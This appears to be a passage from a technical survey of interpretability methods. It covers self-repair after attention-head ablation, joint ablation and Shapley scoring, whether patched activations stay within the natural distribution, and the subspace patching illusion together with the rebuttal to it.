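In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text in several models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the network partly compensated for the ablation. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it was larger than the effect that had been removed.

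Some of this repair required no response from any head or neuron. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the scale falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

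If a logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, then losing the head's effect changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale has offset 38% of the drop. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough.

The kind of ablation also matters. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the scale fell on 91% of them with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing a head in the last layer could even raise the correct token's logit when the head was helping to predict that token.

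Another part of the repair came from later neurons that normally cancel some of the head's direct effect. When the head is removed, this cancelling stops too, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair in the last MLP layer, but they were different neurons on different prompts.

### Does repair persist in larger and newer models?

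Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured each source of repair separately on IOI in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contribute most to retrieving the right name, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Suppression heads, which normally lower the score of the predicted name, contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less. Other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed the remaining 0.14.

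They then compared Pythia models of different sizes, trained on the same data, at the same amount of direct damage.

| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss from the ablated heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the output | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Suppression in the undamaged model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The smallest model more than made up for the damage, while the largest recovered about a quarter of it. Much of the difference comes from the effect in the last row, since a model with little suppression has little to release. But size can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found about 70% recovery in a model with seven billion parameters. They removed whole layers and studied factual recall, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

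Gupta and colleagues also found repair after cruder damage. They used a deliberately poor method to round the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to four bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested four newer models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They asked whether the compensating parts switch on after damage or respond to the damaged signal all the time. The models judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons gradually from their normal activation to the one they have on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They measured how much each later unit contributed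 to the right verdict at every step, and fitted

E(λ) = c + γλ

λ is 1 at the normal activation, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite one. Straight lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A unit that switched on only after serious damage would instead give a flat line followed by a bend. Of the 81 units tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the unit contributed more as the core's signal weakened.

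Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is a fixed response that is already present in the undamaged model and that ablation only exposes. The straight lines support this for small and moderate distortions. But the researchers call every unit with a negative slope a "counterweight", and a negative slope doesn't show that the unit opposes the answer on a normal run. A backup unit that helps a little on a normal run and more after damage also has a negative slope. The study also covers only one task, and its units came from a list selected for output weights that raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity.

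Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. Much of the gap is probably due to the type of distortion. Deleting a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, but replacing an activation with its value on a matching statement doesn't necessarily do so.

### Removing several parts at once

Researchers can detect redundancy by removing the parts together. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times the damage that the separate effects of all eleven heads would predict. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a much larger discrepancy in transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, where removing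 a group of early components together did 14 times the damage that their separate effects predicted.

Removing more components can also do less damage than removing fewer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads in the IOI circuit did. A joint ablation therefore measures only the effect of the particular group removed.

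The difficulty is the number of groups. With 144 heads there are 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in all. Gong and colleagues avoid most of these by fixing one group in advance. Their score for another component u, given a removed group S, is

growth(u) = (effect of ablating u when S is missing) − (effect of ablating u when S is present)

Removing a raises the effect of b from 0 to 1 in the max example and lowers it from 1 to 0 in the min example. For each prompt, the method needs two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, for a total of 284 with the 141 heads other than the name movers. The change in u's effect combines u's interactions with every subset of S, without separating them.

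On IOI, the score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, the figure dropped to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The score therefore detected backups for the name movers specifically, not a general reaction to damage.

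The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. In 12 further tests, the score's rank correlation with directly measured repair was positive 11 times but averaged only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tried the method on eight other models, looking for heads that help continue a repeated sequence of tokens. The heads it selected beat random heads in all eight models, but beat the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five. The method also requires the researcher to already know the first group.

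To sample lesions, a researcher removes many different combinations of parts and estimates each part's Shapley value from the results, without needing a starting group. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies this to the filters of convolutional networks and reduces the number of runs with a bandit algorithm, which uses early results to decide where to sample next. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) scores all 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that sends each token through a few specialised MLPs, or experts, in every layer. An exact calculation would need 2²⁵⁶ combinations. Even removing the experts one by one in a single random order takes 256 evaluations of the model on the whole test set.

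The scores distinguished expendable experts from essential ones. The model normally solved about 65% of a set of school maths problems. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered its accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced it to zero. Dixit and colleagues suggest that removing the 70 had a small effect partly because of redundancy, but many of those experts may contribute little to arithmetic. Shapley values can't distinguish these explanations because they average each expert's contribution over all combinations of the other experts.

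In a small digit classifier, redundancy depended on whether training penalised large weights. With the penalty, removing the 40 most important of the 200 hidden neurons reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Without it, the same removal reduced accuracy only to 50%.

Another way to limit the search is to look first for parts that tend to act together. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the network's answers, then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions to find recurring groups. Ablating 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two groups most associated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Such groups are reasonable candidates for joint ablation, though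 channels that contribute together aren't necessarily substitutes for one another.

### A mechanism of the network or a by-product of the distortion

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates a model's layers in ordinary use, so it is unclear why training would produce it. One early explanation was dropout, a training method that randomly switches activations off. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident and so favor networks that still work when this happens.

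Normalisation is the clearest case of apparent repair that is only a by-product. It rescales the residual stream, so this repair depends on how the ablation changes the stream's length. Holding the scale at the value it has without the ablation removes this part of the effect.

Suppression probably has a use in the undamaged network. In the four smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that the preference for the right name rose above its final value in the middle layers, then fell before the output. They suggest that suppression heads correct this overshoot. If so, repair is a side effect. In the two largest models, where suppression was weaker, the preference was highest at the output. Suppression and the overshoot also broadly rose and fell together during training, but nobody has yet manipulated one to see whether the other changes.

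The backup name movers are harder to dismiss, because their response accounts for part of the repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond. Their method also picked out the backups even more reliably with the normalisation scale held fixed, at 98% instead of 94%. Even on a normal run, the backups together contributed 0.57 logits directly, and this rose to 1.68 after the name movers were removed.

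Rushing and Nanda suggest that a network can compensate for a lost head without having developed spare components for that purpose. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, several heads can do the same task, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the task is finished. If an ablation removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task. In support, they report that the backups copy names in some ordinary text, and begin to do so on IOI when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But the network didn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences, so the hypothesis may apply only to some tasks.

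## Do distorted states stay within the training distribution, and when does it matter?

The prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" are both ordinary English. If a researcher copies an activation from one run into the other, part of the resulting state comes from a sentence about Rome and the rest from a sentence about Paris, and perhaps no real sentence would produce that combination. "Within the training distribution" can therefore mean that the inputs resemble the training data, or that the internal states resemble those the network produces on such data, which make up the natural distribution. A distortion can move the internal state outside the natural distribution even when the input is ordinary.

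Staying within the training distribution is a stricter standard than reachability, because a state that some input can reach may still never occur on ordinary data. Whether a state meets this standard also depends on how much of the state you examine, since a copied activation can be natural on its own but inconsistent with the rest of the state.

### Natural parts in unnatural combinations

Suppose the natural states lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their average is the centre of the circle, which is 1 unit away from every natural state. Mean ablation would replace the network's state with this average on every input. It can also produce unnatural states whenever the natural ones follow a curve, as they do for the character counts that Gurnee and colleagues studied, because the average of points on a curve usually lies off it.

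Swapping coordinates between two natural states can produce a state outside the natural distribution, even when that distribution has no hole. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a disc of radius r. If two natural states differ from the centre by (u₁, u₂) and (v₁, v₂), copying the first coordinate of the first state into the second gives a state that differs from the centre by (u₁, v₂). This state lies outside the disc if u₁² + v₂² > r². For example, if the original differences are (r, 0) and (0, r), both states are on the edge, and the swap gives (r, r), which is √2·r, or about 1.41r, from the centre.

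They also prove more generally that, among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes contains the result of every possible swap. Repeated swaps can combine any natural value of one coordinate with any natural values of the others, so the shape has to contain all of those combinations.

The theorem guarantees that some swaps leave the distribution, but not that most do. If you pick both states uniformly at random from the disc, the swap lands outside it with probability ½ − 4/π², or about 9.5%.

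### How far three common methods move the state

Grant and colleagues measured the divergence from natural states for three methods in language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states for two conditions. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a task that requires the model to track which attribute belongs to which entity, with 100 texts and four token positions, and averaged the result over all layers.
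- SAE reconstruction replaces a state with the sparse autoencoder's version of it. They used 2,000 states from layer 25 of the same model.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps a learned subspace between two runs. They used 1,000 states from a seven-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

Their main measure was the earth mover's distance. For two sets of equal size, it is the smallest average distance possible when each state in one set is paired with a different state in the other. If the natural states are 0 and 2 and the distorted states are both 1, the states in each pair are 1 apart, so the distance is 1.

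Two samples of natural states also differ a little, so the measure needs a baseline. Each distorted state is meant to imitate a natural state, such as the one the model would have if the text really had the swapped attribute. Grant and colleagues used the distance between the original natural states and the imitated ones as the baseline. If the imitated states in the example were 0.1 and 1.9, the baseline would be 0.1.

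The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods. Grant and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the methods or the conclusions drawn from them wrong. The measure treats every direction alike, whether or not later layers respond to it. The SAE result also concerns the whole reconstruction, whereas ablating one latent and keeping the SAE's error term, as recommended earlier, changes the state only by that latent's contribution. But some experiments distort states much more than these three methods normally do. Grant and colleagues mention work that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

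### Divergence that the rest of the network ignores

Suppose a later layer uses only the sum h₁ + h₂. Adding (5, −5) could take the state far from any natural one, but the layer would compute exactly the same result. In general, Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space of a function ψ, such as the late part of the network, as

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

where X is a set of states. A change in this space is harmless to a claim about what ψ does as a whole. It can still undermine a claim about the steps inside ψ. In the example, the contributions of h₁ and h₂ each change by 5, even though their sum does not.

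A distorted state can also be harmless because it stays on the same side of a decision boundary. Suppose a network represents two quantities, a and b, and a later layer uses only the sign of b. On natural inputs, b is 1 when a is low and 3 when a is high. Copying b from an input with low a into one with high a gives high a with b = 1, which never occurs naturally. The answer stays the same because b is still positive, so the unnatural combination does not weaken a claim that the sign of b determines this part of the answer.

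Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher is claiming. A researcher may even deliberately change activations within the null space to check that the network ignores them.

### An answer that flips through a silent unit

Harm is easiest to see in a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed. Its state has four numbers, which feed three ReLU units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

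u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. A positive score means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. Each class has two natural states, case 1 and case 2.

To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages. The average for A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average for B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). For case 1 of class B, the state changes from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The units then compute:

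- u₁ = max(0, 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.25 − 0.5) = max(0, −0.25) = 0
- u₂ = max(0, 0.5 − 0.5) = 0
- u₃ = max(0, 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5) = 0.5

The table shows this result alongside the natural states, the other distorted state, and the midpoint of the two natural A states.

| State | Four numbers | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
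| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distorted B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distorted B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of the A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In case 1 the answer flips to A entirely through u₃, which is 0 on all four natural states. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A researcher who looked only at the answer would think the distortion had reproduced what makes the network answer A, but on natural inputs that answer comes through u₁ or u₂.

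The flip in case 2 goes through u₁, which is also active in one of the natural A states, so checking for normally silent units would catch case 1 but not case 2. But u₁ is active in case 2 only because the fourth number adds 0.25 to it, and that number is 0 in both natural A states.

As further evidence that the divergence caused the flip in case 1, Grant and colleagues move the distorted state to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A states. This silences u₃, and the answer returns to B. But the nearest point is the midpoint, which scores 0, while every other point on the line scores above 0, including the two natural A states. The same correction also moves the distorted state in case 2 to the midpoint, so it would cancel the flip through u₁ too. An average of natural states is therefore not a reliable guide to how the network behaves on natural states.

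Grant and colleagues also propose a practical test for harmlessness. The researcher finds the natural states of the intended class closest to the distorted one, fits a flat surface to them, and takes v to be the part of the distorted state that lies outside this surface. The researcher then adds v to many natural states and counts it as harmless if the output hardly changes for all of them.

For case 1, v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the natural A states raises their scores from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, so a test that compares scores flags it. But all four natural states keep their class, so a test that compares only classes would not flag it. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the test is approximate and can fail.

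### Changes that stay dormant

It is especially likely to fail when the harm appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal c from elsewhere in the network. The class with the highest value wins, and ties go to the earlier letter:

- A has the value u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃;
- B has the value 0.25;
- C has the value u₃ + c − 1.

In case 1, the distorted state has A and B both at 0.25 and C at c − 0.5. The network outputs A when c is at most 0.75 and C when c is higher. On the natural states, it outputs C only when c exceeds 1.25. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the distortion therefore makes the network output C, which it would not do for any natural state of class A or B. Tests run only with c = 0 would not reveal this.

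Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every context, which isn't feasible. They recommend reporting how far a distortion moves the state from the natural distribution, excluding changes in the null-space, and repeating the experiment in varied contexts. These examples prove that such failures are possible, but they come from networks built to exhibit them, so we can't use them to estimate how often a language model fails this way.

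Copying real activations is not a complete protection either. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, a layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the answer depends on the sign of y. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel. Two natural states are (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The sign flips as if h₂ carried the answer, although on natural inputs h₃ and h₄ determine it. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation between two neurons unlikely in practice. But methods that learn a direction by gradient descent don't have to rely on two neurons happening to cancel, because they can search for any direction that changes the answer.

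### The subspace patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a search can find a direction that controls the answer, but lies in a part of the network that doesn't normally affect it. The full version of the paper gives a small example, in which a network turns an input x into the state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so the output is x and comes from h₃. The component h₁ is disconnected because the output ignores it, and h₂ is dormant because it is always 0, though changing it would change the output.

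We now patch from a run with x = 5, whose state is (5, 0, 5), into a run with x = 1, whose state is (1, 0, 1). If the patch transfers x, the output should become 5.

| What the patch copies | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect, but patching along the direction that combines them transfers x perfectly. The two runs differ along this direction because h₁ differs, and patching along it also changes h₂, which affects the output. h₃, which normally carries x, keeps its old value of 1.

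Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the two-name sentences (IOI). They studied the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and the name movers that read those heads' signal. The IOI circuit doesn't include this MLP. They used DAS to find a single direction in its activations that transfers the order of the two names between sentences, so that the model would prefer the wrong name. For comparison, they did the same for the residual stream after layer 8.

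The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average after the patch. "Connected part" means the learned direction without the component that the next weights map to zero. These next weights are the output weights for the MLP and the name movers' query weights for the residual stream.

| What the patch copies | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
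|---|---|---|
| MLP, all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying everything in the MLP slightly helped the right answer, but copying only one direction removed almost half of the model's preference for it. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of this effect, as expected from the small example, because the difference between the two runs comes from the disconnected part and the effect comes from the dormant part. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect when its disconnected part was removed.

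Makelov and colleagues also measured what the MLP added to the residual stream along a direction that controls the name movers' attention. Normally this contribution barely depended on the order of the names, but after the patch it depended strongly on the order. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could find a direction with a larger effect than the one they had found in the trained MLP. That makes it hard to argue that the original direction reflects something the MLP learned in training.

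They found the illusion again in factual recall, using 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. For each pair, DAS found a direction in one MLP that changed the recalled fact, for example from Paris to Rome. Copying all of the MLP's activations or only the connected part had a negligible effect. The difference between the two runs had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the disconnected part of the direction and about 0.4 with the connected part.

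Dormant directions may explain an odd result about editing facts. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that a rank-one edit, a small change to an MLP's weights, can alter a fact even in a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues prove that any patch along one direction has a matching rank-one edit with the same effect at that token. A successful edit may therefore work through a dormant direction, so it doesn't necessarily show where the model stores the fact.

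They expect the illusion to be common wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Popular models have MLPs four times as wide as the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in such an MLP have no influence on its output. The signal passing through the residual stream can usually also be read from the MLP's activations, which provides the disconnected direction. The MLP's output weights can usually write almost any vector to the residual stream, including that signal, which provides the dormant direction. They support this informal argument with checks on the weights but don't claim to have proved it.

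### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the label "interpretability illusion" and the evidence for it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger, who introduced DAS, co-wrote both papers.

Their deepest objection is that "dormant" depends on how you describe the network. In the small example, h₂ is always 0. But you could describe the state (x, 0, x) by its components along (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) instead. The contributions of these three directions to the output are x, −x and x, so the network computes

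x − x + x = x

In this description, the direction (1, 1, 0) carries x on every input and contributes as much to the output as h₃ does, so it is not dormant. Linear algebra gives no reason to prefer one description to the other, so Wu and colleagues think the patch reveals how the network represents x in a distributed way.

They also argue that Makelov and colleagues' main test would reject a direction that both sides consider faithful. One such direction in the example is h₃, or (0, 0, 1). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so changes perpendicular to that vector don't affect the output. h₃ therefore splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect, and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching along only the connected part changes it to 1.8, a fifth of the effect. They say there is no reason for the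 directions in which natural states vary to be perpendicular to those that have no effect through the next weights.

That calculation depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original experiments did, removes the loss. Patching along the rescaled direction gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but say it would make the loss even larger. More generally, if the two runs differ only along the chosen direction, patching along its rescaled connected part passes the same change to the next layer as patching along the full direction. The example therefore doesn't show that the test as used in GPT-2 rejects faithful directions.

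The rescaled test can also miss an illusion when the connected part overlaps with the signal the network uses. In this example, the output responds to only one direction, so (1, 1, 0) and h₃ have the same connected part once rescaled, and both pass.

Wu and colleagues have a simpler objection to the IOI evidence, which is that the learned direction in the MLP flipped at most 4.2% of answers on a task GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. Their own work with DAS often reaches about 85% accuracy, so they would treat 4.2% as a failure to find anything. This criticism is fair, because a researcher who checked accuracy would not have mistaken the IOI result for a success. It applies less to the factual recall experiments, where the patches did change the recalled facts. But DAS had only one pair of facts to fit each time in those experiments, and Makelov and colleagues themselves suggest that the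 illusion is strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

Both sides accept that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about what this shows about an ordinary run. Describing the example as x − x + x doesn't settle the disagreement, because the first two terms always cancel on natural inputs, and the patch works by breaking that cancellation. Either (1, 1, 0) or h₃ will do for someone who only wants to control the output. The difference matters to someone who wants to know which damage to the state would remove the output, because setting h₃ to 0 removes it, while setting h₁ and h₂ to 0 changes nothing.

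The natural states in the example all lie on the line through (1, 0, 1), which Wu and colleagues call the data-induced submanifold. An interchange intervention is guaranteed to stay on this line only if it copies the whole state, though they write that such interventions stay on it by construction. Both successful patches leave the line. Copying h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), where the mismatch between h₁ and h₃ is harmless because the output ignores h₁. Copying along (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), where h₂, which is 0 in every natural state, has become 2 and contributes 4 of the 5 units of output. Distance from the line doesn't separate the two cases well, since the harmless state is about 2.8 away and the misleading one is about 2.4 away.

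Whether or not the effect is called an "illusion", Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, at a point that all the relevant information must pass through, so that no signal can bypass the patch. They also recommend gathering evidence beyond the model's final answer. For their direction in the residual stream, they confirmed that the heads known to produce the name-order signal write to it, and that it clearly separates sentences with the two name orders without any distortion.

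### Checks in work from 2026

Some recent studies report how far their own distortions move activations from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes steering, patching and noising experiments on Gemma 3, a language model that was asked to state its confidence in an answer. As a baseline, the study measured how much natural activations at the same token positions differ across 3,000 trials, comparing their directions by cosine similarity and their lengths by ratio.

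Before patching, the states at two neighbouring token positions in layer 25 both had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the clean states, so patching moved them by similarly small amounts. It recovered 24.3% of the effect on confidence at one position and −1.4% at the next. If the effect had come from general disruption, the two positions should have responded alike.

This comparison makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway at the first position. A cosine similarity of 0.999 still allows a sideways change of about 4.5% of the state's length, and neither measure shows whether natural states vary in the direction of that change. A state can match simple statistics without being natural, as Finlayson and colleagues' artificial states illustrate.

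*reward-lens* (2026) turns the distinction between harmless and harmful divergence into software. It is a library for studying reward models, which are networks that score a language model's responses. For each component, it fits a Gaussian to activations from normal runs and calculates the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

μ is the mean of the normal activations and Σ is their covariance, so D measures distance relative to how much the activations usually vary in each direction. The library flags any activation with D above 2. It labels the divergence harmless if the patch changes the output by less than 10% of the original difference between the two runs, and pernicious otherwise. Its reliability score is the share of components that are not pernicious, and it gives a warning if the score is below 0.7.

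An automatic warning is useful, but these rules can mislead in several ways:

- For Gaussian activations, about 5% of natural values exceed a distance of 2 if the component has one number, and 14% if it has two. With 64 numbers the typical natural distance is about 8, so the threshold, applied as written, would flag nearly everything.
- A Gaussian can't represent a hole. For natural states on a circle, the empty centre has D = 0, while every natural state has D = 1.41, so the least natural point looks the most typical.
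- The size of the effect doesn't reveal its cause. An off-distribution patch that works through the network's normal mechanism would also have a large effect and count as pernicious, and a dormant change would count as harmless until the right context came along.

Grant and colleagues measure divergence in real models and demonstrate harm in constructed ones, and they note that there is still no principled way to classify harmful divergence. *reward-lens* credits them with showing that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious, but they did not measure this. Makelov and colleagues come closer to showing harm in a trained language model, but only in two tasks and in models from the GPT-2 family.

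### Which conclusions survive

Even when a distorted state lies outside the training distribution, the experiment shows how that change to the state affected the output on the inputs tested. This is a fact about the network's weights. It is enough for someone who wants to steer the model, provided they test the change in the contexts where they plan to use it.

Replacing a representation with a constant can also show that the network can do without the information at that place, even if the constant is not a natural value. The constant carries nothing about the input, so if the network still answers correctly across inputs, the necessary information must have reached the output by another route. The network may not use that route on a normal run, because of the compensation described earlier.

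It is much less safe to infer the opposite, that the network needed the information, from a drop in performance. The unfamiliar state may have caused the drop, as with the Gaussian noise in causal tracing and the wrong offset in zero ablation. Comparing two distortions helps if both take the state equally far from the natural distribution but only one has the effect, as with the two token positions in Gemma 3. The comparison helps less if one distortion also activates a hidden pathway, which can happen even when the distortions are the same size.

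Claims about how the network normally reaches its answer need evidence from undistorted runs. For example, if a direction carries the order of two names, undistorted states should shift along it when the order changes, earlier components should produce that shift, and later ones should use it. The units that produce the effect after the distortion should also be active on natural inputs that call for the same answer. This is easy to check for ReLU units, which are exactly 0 when inactive. Units in models such as GPT-2 are rarely exactly 0, so the researcher has to choose a threshold below which a unit counts as inactive. Even a unit that passes this check can respond to the distorted state for a reason that doesn't arise on natural inputs, as case 2 of the four-number example showed.

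## Can distortions be kept realistic, and at what price?

Suppose an internal state has two entries, x₁ and x₂, that are equal on every ordinary input, and the later part of the network outputs x₁. Setting x₁ to 0 in the state (1, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0, but it creates the state (0, 1), which never occurs naturally. Setting both entries to 0 avoids this if (0, 0) occurs naturally. The output again falls to 0, but you can no longer tell which entry it depended on. The remedies for unnatural states all involve some version of this trade-off.

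### Choosing donors more carefully

In activation patching, the run that supplies the replacement is called the donor. Copying the donor's entire state at the cut is always realistic, but it only reproduces the donor's normal output, so the researcher can't learn where in the state the information lies. Learning that requires copying only part of the state, which Grant and colleagues proved can produce a state outside the natural distribution.

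A researcher could instead accept only donors that match the original run in the part that isn't replaced. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 10 but never differ by more than 1. Copying x₁ from a random donor into the state (5, 5) could give (0, 5), which violates that constraint. Donors with x₂ = 5 have x₁ between 4 and 6, so copying from them keeps the state realistic but never changes x₁ by more than 1. If the state is on an activation plateau, a change that small may have no visible effect. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, every matching donor has the same x₁ as the original run, so the swap changes nothing.

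### The counterfactual latent loss

DAS picks a subspace because swapping it produces the predicted answer, however unnatural the resulting state is. Grant and colleagues add a second training goal, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which penalises differences between swapped and natural states.

The loss needs a target for each swap. Suppose the hypothesis has two variables, colour and shape, and a swap should turn the state for a red square into one for a blue square. The researcher collects m natural states from inputs with blue squares and averages them:

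h_CL = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_m) / m

With h′ as the state after the swap, the loss is

L_CL = ½‖h′ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine similarity. It reaches its minimum of −½ when h′ equals the target. Training then minimises L_DAS + εL_CL, where L_DAS is the usual DAS loss and ε sets the weight of the new term.

The small network from the subspace patching illusion shows what this term does. Its natural states are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The patch carries x = 5 into a run with x = 1, so the target is (5, 0, 5).

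| Direction swapped | New state | Output | CL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 11.6 |
| (0, 0, 1), which is h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 7.6 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | −0.5 |

The usual loss doesn't distinguish these directions, because all three give the right output. The CL loss is highest for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0). But it is also lower for (1, 0, 1) than for h₃ alone, although swapping (1, 0, 1) also copies h₁, which doesn't affect the output. Minimizing the CL loss favours the direction in which natural states vary, whether or not the late part uses all of it.

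Grant and colleagues added the CL loss to the DAS experiment on the Llama-based model whose divergence they had measured. Few inputs in the original dataset had the right combination of values, so they generated a suitable text for every swap. For small values of ε, the earth mover's distance from the natural states fell while accuracy held steady or perhaps rose slightly. They present this result as a curve rather than a single figure.

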